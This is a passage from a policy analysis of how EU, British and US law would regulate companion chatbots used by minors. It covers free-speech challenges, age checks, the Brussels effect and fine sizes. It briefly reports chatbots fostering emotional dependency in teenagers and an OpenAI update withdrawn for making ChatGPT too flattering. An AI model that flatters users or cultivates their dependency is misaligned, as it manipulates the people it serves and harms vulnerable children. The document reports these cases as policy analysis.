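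Ahmed is a permanent US resident, so he risked detention as well as exclusion. He sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him, according to Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist* (2025). In March 2026 a coalition of technology researchers challenged the wider policy of denying or revoking visas for this kind of work. The court suspended the policy on 14 July, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers. In November the court confirmed that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph. Washington is not known to have lifted the bans on the four Europeans living abroad.

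A complaint about government pressure at least fits Breton, who held public office and had threatened a platform with legal consequences. But the campaigners had published research and lobbied, and punishing them for that is hard to reconcile with a policy of defending free speech.

### Did Americans lose access to anything?

The cases that critics cite give only partial support to the claim that European rules spill over into the United States.

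| Case | What happened | Did Americans lose access? |
|---|---|---|
| American film about vaccines, 2022 | The Commission asked platforms why it was still available, and YouTube removed it | Probably |
| TikTok's content rules, 2024 | TikTok changed its worldwide rules, mainly to comply with the DSA | Probably, to some posts |
| Slovak election, 2023 | TikTok treated some common opinions about gender as hate speech | The evidence concerns Slovakia |
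| Breton's letter to Elon Musk, 2024 | Breton warned X before Musk's live interview with Trump | No, the interview went ahead |
| Polish request about a post on electric vehicles | TikTok found no violation | No |
| German request about a post calling for deportations | X seems to have removed the post | Unclear |
| Ofcom's fines on 4chan | 4chan refused to comply | No |

The TikTok case is the strongest. The House Judiciary Committee obtained an internal document that described TikTok's new rules as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The rules covered "coded statements" that normalise unequal treatment and misinformation that undermines public trust. Both categories are broad enough to include political opinions that American law protects. The committee's summary does not name an American post that TikTok removed under these rules, but TikTok probably removed some,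 since the rules applied worldwide.

The vaccine film is a weaker example. YouTube told the Commission in December 2022 that it had removed the film. Google says it removes a video worldwide if the video breaks YouTube's own guidelines, so Americans probably lost access too. But the DSA's duties did not yet apply to any platform, and YouTube already had rules against vaccine misinformation. The Commission may only have pointed out a film that YouTube would have removed anyway.

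The committee's Democratic members replied to the 2025 report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They point out that the DSA lets a company apply separate rules in Europe, and that platforms had left up the flagged posts in all but one of the report's examples. They also cite a Commission figure that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative, to enforce their own terms. But the Republicans' main argument is that European pressure changes the terms themselves, which that figure doesn't measure.

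The Democrats are right about what the law requires, but the Republicans are partly right about what companies do. If TikTok removes an American's post everywhere, it hardly helps that the company could have kept it up outside Europe. Still, none of these cases shows a company removing lawful American speech to comply with a child-safety rule. Among chatbots, the closest example of European regulation possibly affecting users elsewhere is Replika's restriction on sexual conversations, which also applied to new users outside Italy.

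### A lawsuit against the British regulator

4chan, an anonymous American message board, tried to get an American court to stop Ofcom from enforcing Britain's Online Safety Act against it. Ofcom had applied the Act to the site partly because 4chan told advertisers that about 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, which would be at least 1.4 million people. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content. In August it provisionally decided to fine 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, then sued Ofcom in Washington. Ofcom continued to act against 4chan, and *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) puts its 2026 penalties against the site at £520,000, partly for failures in its age checks.

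A federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom counts as part of the British state, which American law generally protects from lawsuits. He did not rule on the merits of the Online Safety Act. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes his statement that the court "expresses no view" on whether Ofcom had violated any American's rights.

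The judge suggested that 4chan would be in a stronger position if Ofcom tried to collect in an American court. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title overstates Ofcom's position. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Ofcom can still ask a British court to block the site.

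Dawes also said that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the act since March 2025, according to a report relayed in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British visitors instead, and three were operating as before. The record is better for protecting children than for collecting fines, because a site that blocks Britain is at least harder for a British child to reach. OpenAI could not easily follow 4chan's example, since it has an office and paying customers in Britain.

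### Bills to block foreign fines

Byrne also wrote the first draft of the GRANITE Act. Its "shield" would stop American courts from enforcing foreign orders against speech that the First Amendment protects, and its "sword" would let Americans sue the foreign regulator. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* traces the shield to a 2010 federal law that stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

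The model bill set damages of $10 million for each act of foreign censorship. Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming’s GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* explains that Wyoming's version was weaker because it left foreign governments' immunity in place. That immunity comes from federal law, so a state could hardly remove it. The committee chairman who handled Wyoming's bill reportedly could not explain what it would still accomplish.

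Wyoming's House passed the bill 46–12 in February 2026, but the state Senate ran out of time. Legislators are preparing a new version for 2027 that contains only the shield. Byrne (2026), in *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*, records that a similar bill in West Virginia died in committee and that a New Hampshire legislator filed a shield-only bill in September. A GRANITE bill has been before the US House of Representatives since 27 August, and there is also a Senate version. A rival House proposal, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also let Americans sue foreign regulators. Each of these federal bills will lapse unless it passes both chambers by 3 January 2027.

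The shield would change little, because American courts already refuse to enforce most such orders. The House bill's shield also covers only foreign orders that conflict with the First Amendment, so a chatbot company would have to show that the European rule does. The sword matters more, but the House bill would only let a company obtain a declaration of its rights from a judge in Washington. That would not stop the Commission from fining OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

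### Are a chatbot's words speech?

The First Amendment does not bind the EU or Britain. An American court would consider Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act only if someone asked it to enforce a European fine or if a state copied the article. Washington State has already adopted similar restrictions, effective January 2027, on manipulating minors into prolonging an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

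American judges first ask whether a law regulates speech. If it does, they ask whether the regulation depends on the speech's content. If so, they usually apply "strict scrutiny", under which the government must prove that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail this test. For a law that burdens speech only incidentally, judges usually apply "intermediate scrutiny", which is easier to pass. It requires an important reason and a reasonably close fit between the law and its purpose.

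*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the hardest precedent to overcome for anyone who wants to regulate what chatbots tell children. California had banned the sale of violent video games to under-18s, and the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. The majority held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and interaction with the player. Companion chatbots communicate in much the same way. The majority also said that minors have First Amendment rights. California's studies found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the court wanted evidence of a direct causal link.

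The evidence on companion chatbots is no better so far. The French and Gallup surveys found that users were unhappier or lonelier, but could not show that the chatbots were the cause. Legislators cannot make up for missing evidence by asserting that the need is great. One bill before the U.S. Congress, as introduced, declared that protecting children from unaccountable chatbots that simulate human interaction is "a compelling governmental interest". Courts would probably agree, but they would still ask whether the particular restriction was necessary.

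*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how large platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the ways the laws might apply. Requiring courts to do so makes it harder to overturn a whole law. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that Florida's law is going to trial despite the judge's doubts that anyone could comply with it.

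States had more success in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement by six votes to three. It reasoned that the requirement burdened adults only incidentally, since they could still see the material after proving their age.

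None of these cases settles whether a language model's words count as speech. The issue arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' answers and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

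The decision is a weaker precedent than supporters of regulation sometimes suggest. Conway was only deciding whether the case could continue, one trial judge's ruling does not bind others, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Higher courts will probably protect a chatbot's answers to some extent, at least for the sake of the people reading them, because otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. But protecting answers would not necessarily make memory, notifications and account settings speech too.

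Courts have said little yet about state laws on chatbot conversations, and the nearest known ruling of 2026 concerned images. In September, a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota ban on technology that digitally undresses people in photographs, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for also counting against xAI its delay of almost three months in suing. These are reasons to refuse an emergency order and do not settle whether the ban is constitutional. A state defending a chatbot law would also find it harder to prove emotional dependence than the harm from a fake nude picture.

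### How Article 14 would fare in an American court

Suppose a state enacted Article 14 word for word. Its duties would probably not stand or fall together.

| Duty | Design or content? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid simulating a relationship in ways likely to create dependency | Both | Limits on rewards and notifications might survive, but limits on words probably would not |
| Do not reuse a minor's earlier conversations by default | Mostly design | Would probably survive |
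| Assess risks before release and monitor them | Depends on what the company must write | Uncertain |
| Give parents control over access for under-13s | Access to speech | Uncertain, because courts disagree |
| Do not activate or promote a chatbot on other services | Both | The ban on automatic activation would probably survive |

A useful test for the dependency rule is whether a regulator has to read the chatbot's messages to find a violation. A regulator can establish that a company rewards a child for chatting every day or sends notifications after midnight without reading any messages, but would have to read them to find that the chatbot told a child that nobody else understands her. An American judge would probably treat a ban on such statements as a restriction on content and demand the kind of evidence that California lacked in *Brown*.

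Even a law that addresses only design can be blocked in court. Arkansas banned social media features that companies know can have harmful effects, and a federal court blocked the ban in December 2025. The court thought the ban would probably prohibit too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

A list of forbidden behaviours, such as acting hurt when a child logs off, would be easier to enforce than Article 14's present wording. In the United States, however, it would look more like a list of forbidden statements. The present wording would be no safer there, because judges also strike down speech restrictions for vagueness.

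The memory limit applies whatever the child was talking about, so it looks like a rule about a product rather than speech. California's law on addictive feeds similarly restricts using minors' past behaviour to choose what they see next. A judge refused to block that law in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests and not as speech. A chatbot company would have a better free-speech argument than a social network, because a chatbot writes new sentences from what it remembers.

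Risk assessments raise a free speech problem if they force a company to give opinions about speech. In 2024 an appeals court upheld a block on a California requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Requiring a company to count how often its chatbot discourages users from leaving would be more factual and probably legally safer. Courts do not reject every reporting duty. In August 2026 a judge dismissed X's challenge to a New York law that makes social media companies disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X* (2026).

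The majority in *Brown* doubted that a state may require a parent's permission before a child hears protected speech. Lower courts now disagree on this question. In June 2026 an appeals court sided with Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt's *Netchoice stories* attributes that ruling to a moral panic. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that in the same month a judge in Nebraska blocked a requirement for parental consent but kept one for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages. Oddly, the dashboard may limit children's freedom more than the consent requirement, because a teenager may say less when a parent can read every message than when a parent has only approved the account.

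The ban on automatically turning on a chatbot concerns a default setting. A social network could more plausibly object on free speech grounds to the limits on displaying a chatbot prominently or encouraging minors to use it, because the First Amendment gives some protection to both ranking and advertising.

American states' preferred rules have also faced legal challenges. A court blocked Colorado's compulsory health warnings on social media in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A year later the industry group NetChoice sued New York over similar warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, says these would make companies the state's "mouthpieces". California's required reminder that a companion chatbot is AI is probably safer from such challenges, because courts are more lenient about requiring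 companies to state plain, undisputed facts. DLA Piper's *Virginia’s Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) describes another blocked law, which limited under-16s to one hour of social media a day. The EU KIDS Act proposes the same limit for 13- and 14-year-olds.

### Do age checks end anonymous use?

On the day the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected that adults would also have to prove their age if services must distinguish them from minors. Peters (2026) adds in *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* that the proposal has different rules for four age groups below 18, so a single yes-or-no check is not enough. For accounts that parents control, companies would also have to verify who a child's parents are. CCIA Europe fears that the resulting data would attract criminals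 and complains that the Commission has left important technical requirements for later.

The Commission's main answer is an age-verification app, which it published as a prototype in July 2025. A user proves her age to the app once, for example with an electronic identity card. The app then stores digital proofs that show only that she is over 18, and it sends one to any website that requests it. The website does not receive her name or date of birth, and whoever checked her identity does not learn which website she visited. Each proof works only once, so two websites cannot compare proofs to recognise the same person. A European Parliament committee supported the Commission's work on age assurance in a report it adopted by 32 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

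The app is a good solution for most adults if chatbot companies accept it. It could also issue separate proofs for ages 13 and 15. Proving that an adult is a particular child's parent is harder, because an identity card does not show this. Adults without a smartphone or a suitable document cannot use the app.

Adults who refuse an age check would lose less under the EU proposal than under the Texas pornography law, since they could still use ChatGPT with a teenager's settings. They may not be very anonymous anyway, since many users already give a chatbot company an email address, a payment card and a long record of their worries. Someone who has deliberately stayed anonymous to ask about an illness or an abusive partner would lose more.

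American courts might well accept an age check for a chatbot's erotic role-play mode, because it would closely resemble the check in the Texas case. A check on everyone who uses a general chatbot is harder to defend, because most of the chatbot's answers are lawful for children. The Nebraska judge blocked age verification for social media on First Amendment grounds.

### How European law protects speech

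European law protects free expression through Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, and Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 10 covers the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including protecting health, morals and other people's rights.

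The best-known statement of this freedom comes from a case about a book for children. In 1971 British police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave pupils frank advice on sex and drugs, and a court convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights said that free expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but it ruled against Handyside by thirteen votes to one because Britain was entitled to protect the morals of young readers. An American court applying *Brown* would have required much stronger proof that the book did any harm.

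European law treats children's interests as rights in themselves. Article 24 of the Charter entitles children to the protection and care they need, makes their best interests a primary consideration, and says they may express their views freely. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, also gives them both protection and a right to seek information. A fifteen-year-old who cannot talk to his parents about being gay therefore has a right to be protected from harm by companion chatbots, but also rights to seek information and express himself, which restrictions on those chatbots could limit.

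European judges weigh such interests with a proportionality test. They ask whether a measure helps to achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. When the science is uncertain, they usually defer to legislators more than American judges do, so the existing surveys might be enough to support Article 14. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and internet connections, because it went further than necessary. An age-check system that kept copies of everyone's identity documents could fail for the same reason.

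If the European Parliament restores its proposed minimum age of 16 for AI companions, a company could also challenge the age limit as disproportionate. The company could argue that the design rules in Article 14 are a milder measure, and Parliament would then have to explain why they are not enough.

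## Will companies build one strict product or several different ones?

A company that sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States can build one version that meets the strictest rules it faces, or a separate version for each place. With a single version, a rule written in Brussels also changes what a teenager in Ohio can use, which gives Americans who dislike the rule a better reason to object. Each government's rules mostly affect children in its own territory if the company builds separate versions.

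Anu Bradford (2012) named the first outcome, one strict product, in *The Brussels Effect*. EU standards spread worldwide without any treaty or threat because companies find it cheaper to apply them everywhere. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she also describes a legal version of the effect, in which foreign governments copy EU laws.

Governments have copied little from the EU on children's chatbots. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) suggested that EU rules on AI might spread to US states, notably California, which already had a privacy law similar to the GDPR. But California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, had been in force for more than eight months when the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Any Brussels effect will therefore probably have to come through the companies.

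### Does a chatbot meet Bradford's conditions?

According to Bradford, a government can set rules for the world only if five conditions hold. It must have a large market, the capacity to regulate, and strict rules. The customers must be unable to move elsewhere, and it must be costly to make different versions of the product for different markets.

Market size gives the EU less influence over children's products than over products for everyone. OpenAI will not give up a market of about 450 million people over its settings for teenagers, but a company that finds the rules too expensive could stop serving minors in Europe and keep the adults. The EU has only a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, and many of them don't pay for chatbots.

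LaCasse reports that the proposed EU KIDS Act would require investigations to finish within 90 days, with independent auditors checking new products and companies paying for supervision. The Commission would have to work faster than it did in the DMA and DSA cases described earlier, the quickest of which took 13 months from opening to fine. LaCasse describes the Act's rules as applying to very large platforms, so a medium-sized companion app might deal with a slower national authority.

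It's less certain that Europe will have the strictest rules. The GUARD Act and New York's S 9051 would keep companion chatbots away from minors altogether, which Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act would not. The EU is also trying to simplify its rules while adding new ones. Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*, notes that von der Leyen announced the EU KIDS Act minutes after boasting that simplification would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. If New York's governor signs S 9051, the strictest law facing a large chatbot company could well be American.

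Bradford's fourth condition, that the target of regulation can't easily move elsewhere, explains why consumer products are easier to regulate than finance. A bank can move its money out of Europe, but teenagers will not emigrate to use a warmer chatbot. They can still get around the rules by using a virtual private network, giving a false age, or switching to a small foreign app whose maker ignores European law. Teenagers who are most attached to a companion chatbot have the strongest reason to do this, but nobody has measured how many would.

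The last condition matters most in Bradford's theory because it explains why companies sometimes follow one set of rules everywhere and sometimes don't. She gives several reasons why a company might not vary its products or conduct by country. Two companies cannot merge in the United States and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority effectively decides for everyone. Some computer systems are hard to separate by country, and large-scale production can make one version cheaper even when two are possible. A company may also keep one version to protect its reputation, so that customers elsewhere don't think Europeans get better care.

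### Which parts of a chatbot divide by country?

Most of the rules for children concern parts of the product around the model, which companies can change by country at little cost. A company already knows roughly where a user is and which plan they have, so it can show an age check in Milan but not in Dallas, and store conversations for some accounts but not others. It can also vary the system instructions, the text it gives the model before every conversation, so that the same model flirts with adults but refuses to flirt with teenagers.

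Companies can also easily produce separate reports and audits for each jurisdiction, since California's yearly count of crisis referrals doesn't cover referrals in France. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected transparency rules to spread only weakly beyond the EU, because a company could add a disclaimer to the start of a chatbot conversation for EU customers alone.

Companies already offer different versions of a product in different regions, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI gave the feature to paying users in April 2024, except in Europe and South Korea. A year later it released a stronger version, again leaving out the EU, Britain and several neighbouring countries at first. When it extended a lighter version to free users in June 2025, Europeans had to opt in. OpenAI has therefore already varied by region, for users of all ages, the default setting that Article 14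 would fix for minors.

Model training is much harder to divide. A company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it to behave in certain ways, for example by rewarding answers that people like. This second stage can make the model flattering, which affects every product built on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Changing the system instructions quickly reduced the problem, but OpenAI also had to restore the previous model for users in every country.

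Siegmann and Anderljung call a split at this level "early forking". They argue that a rule is more likely to spread if following it only where it applies would require an early fork, because the company would then have to maintain two models from that point on. It would also have to test both whenever it made a change. Two age groups in four jurisdictions make eight combinations, and a test for emotional dependency might need hundreds of simulated days for each one.

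Whether Article 14 affects products outside Europe could depend on how well system instructions work. If it is enough to tell the model not to act hurt when a child leaves, companies can add that instruction only in Europe. But instructions and other safeguards may weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where dependency is most likely to develop. A company that had to fix this through training would probably train one model for all users.

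However, early forking is less prohibitive than it was in 2022. The second stage of training costs far less than the first, so a company can make a variant of an existing model without starting again. Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024. A company can also withhold a model instead of changing it. When Meta released its first Llama models that could interpret images, in September 2024, it denied the licence to people and companies based in the EU, after complaining of unpredictable regulation there. Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction makes less allowance for the possibility that a rule affecting training will lead a company to offer no product at all.

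### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the best-studied test of how companies respond to a strict European digital law. A 2019 thesis cited by Siegmann and Anderljung found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. The GDPR grants both rights, and at the time no American federal law required most websites to offer them. But some of the websites may have been preparing for California's privacy law, which passed in 2018 and took effect in 2020.

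Some American publishers left the European market instead. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and two months later more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in the EU. A local newspaper in Ohio had almost nothing to gain from readers in Belgium, and a small American companion app might leave Europe for the same reason.

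*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after, recording which outside companies, such as advertisers and firms that count visitors, each site contacted when a page loaded. Websites cut these connections substantially, including websites that the GDPR did not cover. This is good evidence of a spillover, though it shows only that websites sent less data to other companies, not that they redesigned their main product.

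The effect on competition is more worrying. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies when serving EU users. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among these companies rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

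*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest estimated loss. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them implied that the GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Launching fewer apps also means fewer successful ones, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

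That estimate needs caution because the GDPR affected apps worldwide on the same day, leaving no untouched group for comparison, and Google was changing its store policies in the same period. Many of the missing apps may have had hardly any users. The calculation also leaves out the value of privacy. If a companion app closes because its maker cannot stop it from sexualising conversations with twelve-year-olds, the closure counts as a loss in this kind of study, even though the regulator would consider it a success.

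Other work finds smaller effects. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg, Cheyre and colleagues, 2022) compared European news and media websites with American ones. The European sites lost a few page views per visitor but did not publish significantly less. Established publishers could evidently adapt, whereas a developer considering a new app could choose not to launch it.

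In 2019, YouTube settled a US federal complaint about children's data and agreed to stop showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) compared children's channels with other channels in a sample of about 5,000 leading American channels. The children's channels produced 13% less content afterwards, and their views fell by 22%. Rules against advertising to minors, like those in several bills before Congress, could similarly reduce the supply of children's chatbots, both good and bad.

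### What chatbot companies have changed so far

In September 2025, MLex wrote that OpenAI and Character.AI were showing what self-regulation might look like. Companies have made the main changes since then under heavy legal pressure, so "self-regulation" doesn't describe those changes well.

| Change | Where it applied | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Google opened its chatbot Bard, May 2023 | 180 countries, but the EU only from July | Ireland's data regulator wanted more information |
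| Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU, March 2025 | About 18 months after the United States | A dispute with the same regulator over training data |
| OpenAI added parental controls, September 2025 | Worldwide | The Raine family had sued a month earlier |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Worldwide | Lawsuits by American families, an FTC order and the GUARD Act |
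| OpenAI began predicting users' ages, January 2026 | Worldwide, with the EU to follow some weeks later | The Raine lawsuit and an FTC order |
| Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, January 2026 | Worldwide | Reuters' revelations and an approaching trial in New Mexico |

Character.AI made the most drastic change, which it announced on 29 October 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. It first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then replaced their chats with more structured features such as interactive stories. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had reported being under 18, so it could give up teenage users more easily than a social network could.

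OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off memory or voice conversations. They can also alert the parent if the system detects signs of acute distress. Age prediction covers teenagers who never link an account by estimating whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day the user is active and the account's age. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

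OpenAI said regional requirements delayed its age-prediction system in Europe. Privacy law is a likely reason, since the system analyses people's behaviour to guess their age. The delay of a few weeks did little harm, but similar child-safety features could be delayed for longer if data regulators and child-safety regulators disagreed about how much a company may infer about its users.

In August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In October it announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters, starting in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Three months later it suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. If Meta had limited the suspension to the four countries chosen for the first launch of the parental controls,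 parents elsewhere would have found it hard to understand why it had withdrawn the characters from American teenagers but not from their own children.

Companies made most of their changes for minors worldwide, while the European differences were mostly delays and omissions. The worldwide changes followed American lawsuits, investigations and bills, which is the reverse of what the Brussels effect predicts. This pattern doesn't prove a single cause, because regulators in several countries were asking questions at the same time and the table covers only well-known changes by large companies. Replika's restriction on sexual conversations may be an exception, since it followed an Italian order. For Grok, xAI combined a worldwide rule with a local one.

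The companies have so far divided their products more by age than by country. Once a company has a version for teenagers, offering it in another country costs little, and withholding it does some damage to the company's reputation.

### One fourteen-year-old in four places

Suppose an American company offers a companion chatbot that talks to one user at a time. It does not search the web, generate pornography or let users share characters. A fourteen-year-old opens an account and gives her real age. The table shows what the law would require in December 2026 and marks which entries are proposals.

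| | Lyon | Manchester | Los Angeles | A US state with no chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | No chatbot rule in force. Proposed: child settings unless a check shows the user is over 18 | A check suited to the risk, or child settings for everyone, under data-protection guidance | None in SB 243. Apps can receive an age range from devices from January 2027 | None |
| Parental role | A parent must agree if the company relies on consent to use her data. Proposed: parental control of access only under 13 | No consent needed from 13. The app must show her if a parent is monitoring her | No consent needed | None, because COPPA stops at 13 |
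| Memory | General privacy law. Proposed: off by default between conversations, except for safety | General privacy law | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Relationship design | No manipulation that causes significant harm. Proposed: no design likely to create emotional dependency | Guidance against using her data in ways that harm her wellbeing | Reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI. Measures against sexual content | General law on unfair or deceptive practices |
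| Crisis response | No specific duty | No specific duty | A protocol for suicidal users, with referral to crisis services | No specific duty, but a family can sue |
| Largest penalty | 4% of turnover under the GDPR, or 7% for banned manipulation. Proposed: probably 3% or 6% | 4% of turnover under data law. The Online Safety Act's 10% would not apply | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Whatever a court awards, plus any penalty under state consumer law |

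The British guidance in the table is the Children's Code, which the data regulator has applied since 2021 to online services that children are likely to use. It covers companion apps that fall outside the Online Safety Act, but it regulates how they use data more than the content of their conversations.

Only the girl in Los Angeles has a right under a chatbot-specific law to a referral if she says she wants to die. The EU KIDS Act, if passed, would give the girl in Lyon stronger protection against dependency, but the main duties in Article 14 would not clearly require a crisis protocol. European legislators could copy California's protocol requirement at little cost to the companies.

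The proposal would also leave the girl in Lyon largely to manage the chatbot herself, since parental control of access would end at 13. This may be sensible, because parents are not well prepared to help. Galissaire reports that only 32% of French parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of generative AI, and 42% said they had no support. She concludes that the companies should be mainly responsible. In the same survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI.

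In the United States, the CHATBOT Act, a bill before Congress, would require a parent's verified consent for a child's account. The Senate text of another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, defines an "age signal" as machine-readable information about whether a user is 18. If companies could use the same signal across jurisdictions, their products would share one age check even where the resulting duties differed.

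None of the requirements in the table contradict each other, so the company could build one version for teenagers with memory off, no design that encourages dependency, regular reminders and a crisis protocol. This version would probably be lawful in all four places, and it would cost less to engineer than several versions. But the company would have a commercial reason to build more than one, because a chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations will probably hold a teenager's attention less well, and the rules in the last two columns don't require memory to be off.

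Rules that cost little per user and make the product look better are the most likely to spread, as Siegmann and Anderljung also expected. A crisis protocol fits that description, but a memory limit fits it poorly, so a company that profits from long conversations would probably apply one only where the law required it. The FTC chairman's 2025 warning about applying foreign rules to Americans gives companies another reason, or at least an excuse, to keep such limits local.

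### What a violation could cost

The example assumes a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue. At that size, the maximum European or British fine is a percentage of revenue, because that amount is higher than the fixed alternatives, such as the GDPR's €20 million. The last column divides each maximum fine by SB 243's $1,000 per violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Number of $1,000 violations that would cost as much |
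|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most duties (3%) | $30 million | 30,000 |
| GDPR (4%) | $40 million | 40,000 |
| EU KIDS Act, if the reported 6% applies to chatbots | $60 million | 60,000 |
| AI Act, banned practices (7%) | $70 million | 70,000 |
| Online Safety Act, if it covered the app (10%) | $100 million | 100,000 |

Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. The 2025 fines on Apple and Meta came to about 0.15% of revenue. At that rate, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $1.5 million, the same as for 1,500 violations in California at $1,000 each.

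The Californian figure is even harder to predict. Suppose the app fails to remind 50,000 Californian teenagers to take a break. At one violation each, the damages would be $50 million if all of them could prove an injury and $500,000 if only 1% could. But a court might count every missed reminder separately, and with ten each, the total would range from $5 million to $500 million. Winning plaintiffs can also recover their lawyers' fees and ask the court to order changes to the product.

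A regulator sets the amount of a European fine, up to a ceiling that the company can calculate in advance. American damages are harder to predict because they depend on how many people sue and what each can prove. A family whose child has died can also sue under ordinary liability law, as the Raines did, and is not limited to SB 243's $1,000. This uncertainty helps explain why companies responded so quickly to American lawsuits, although publicity about a child's death may have mattered as much as the money.

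### Who pays for the rules?

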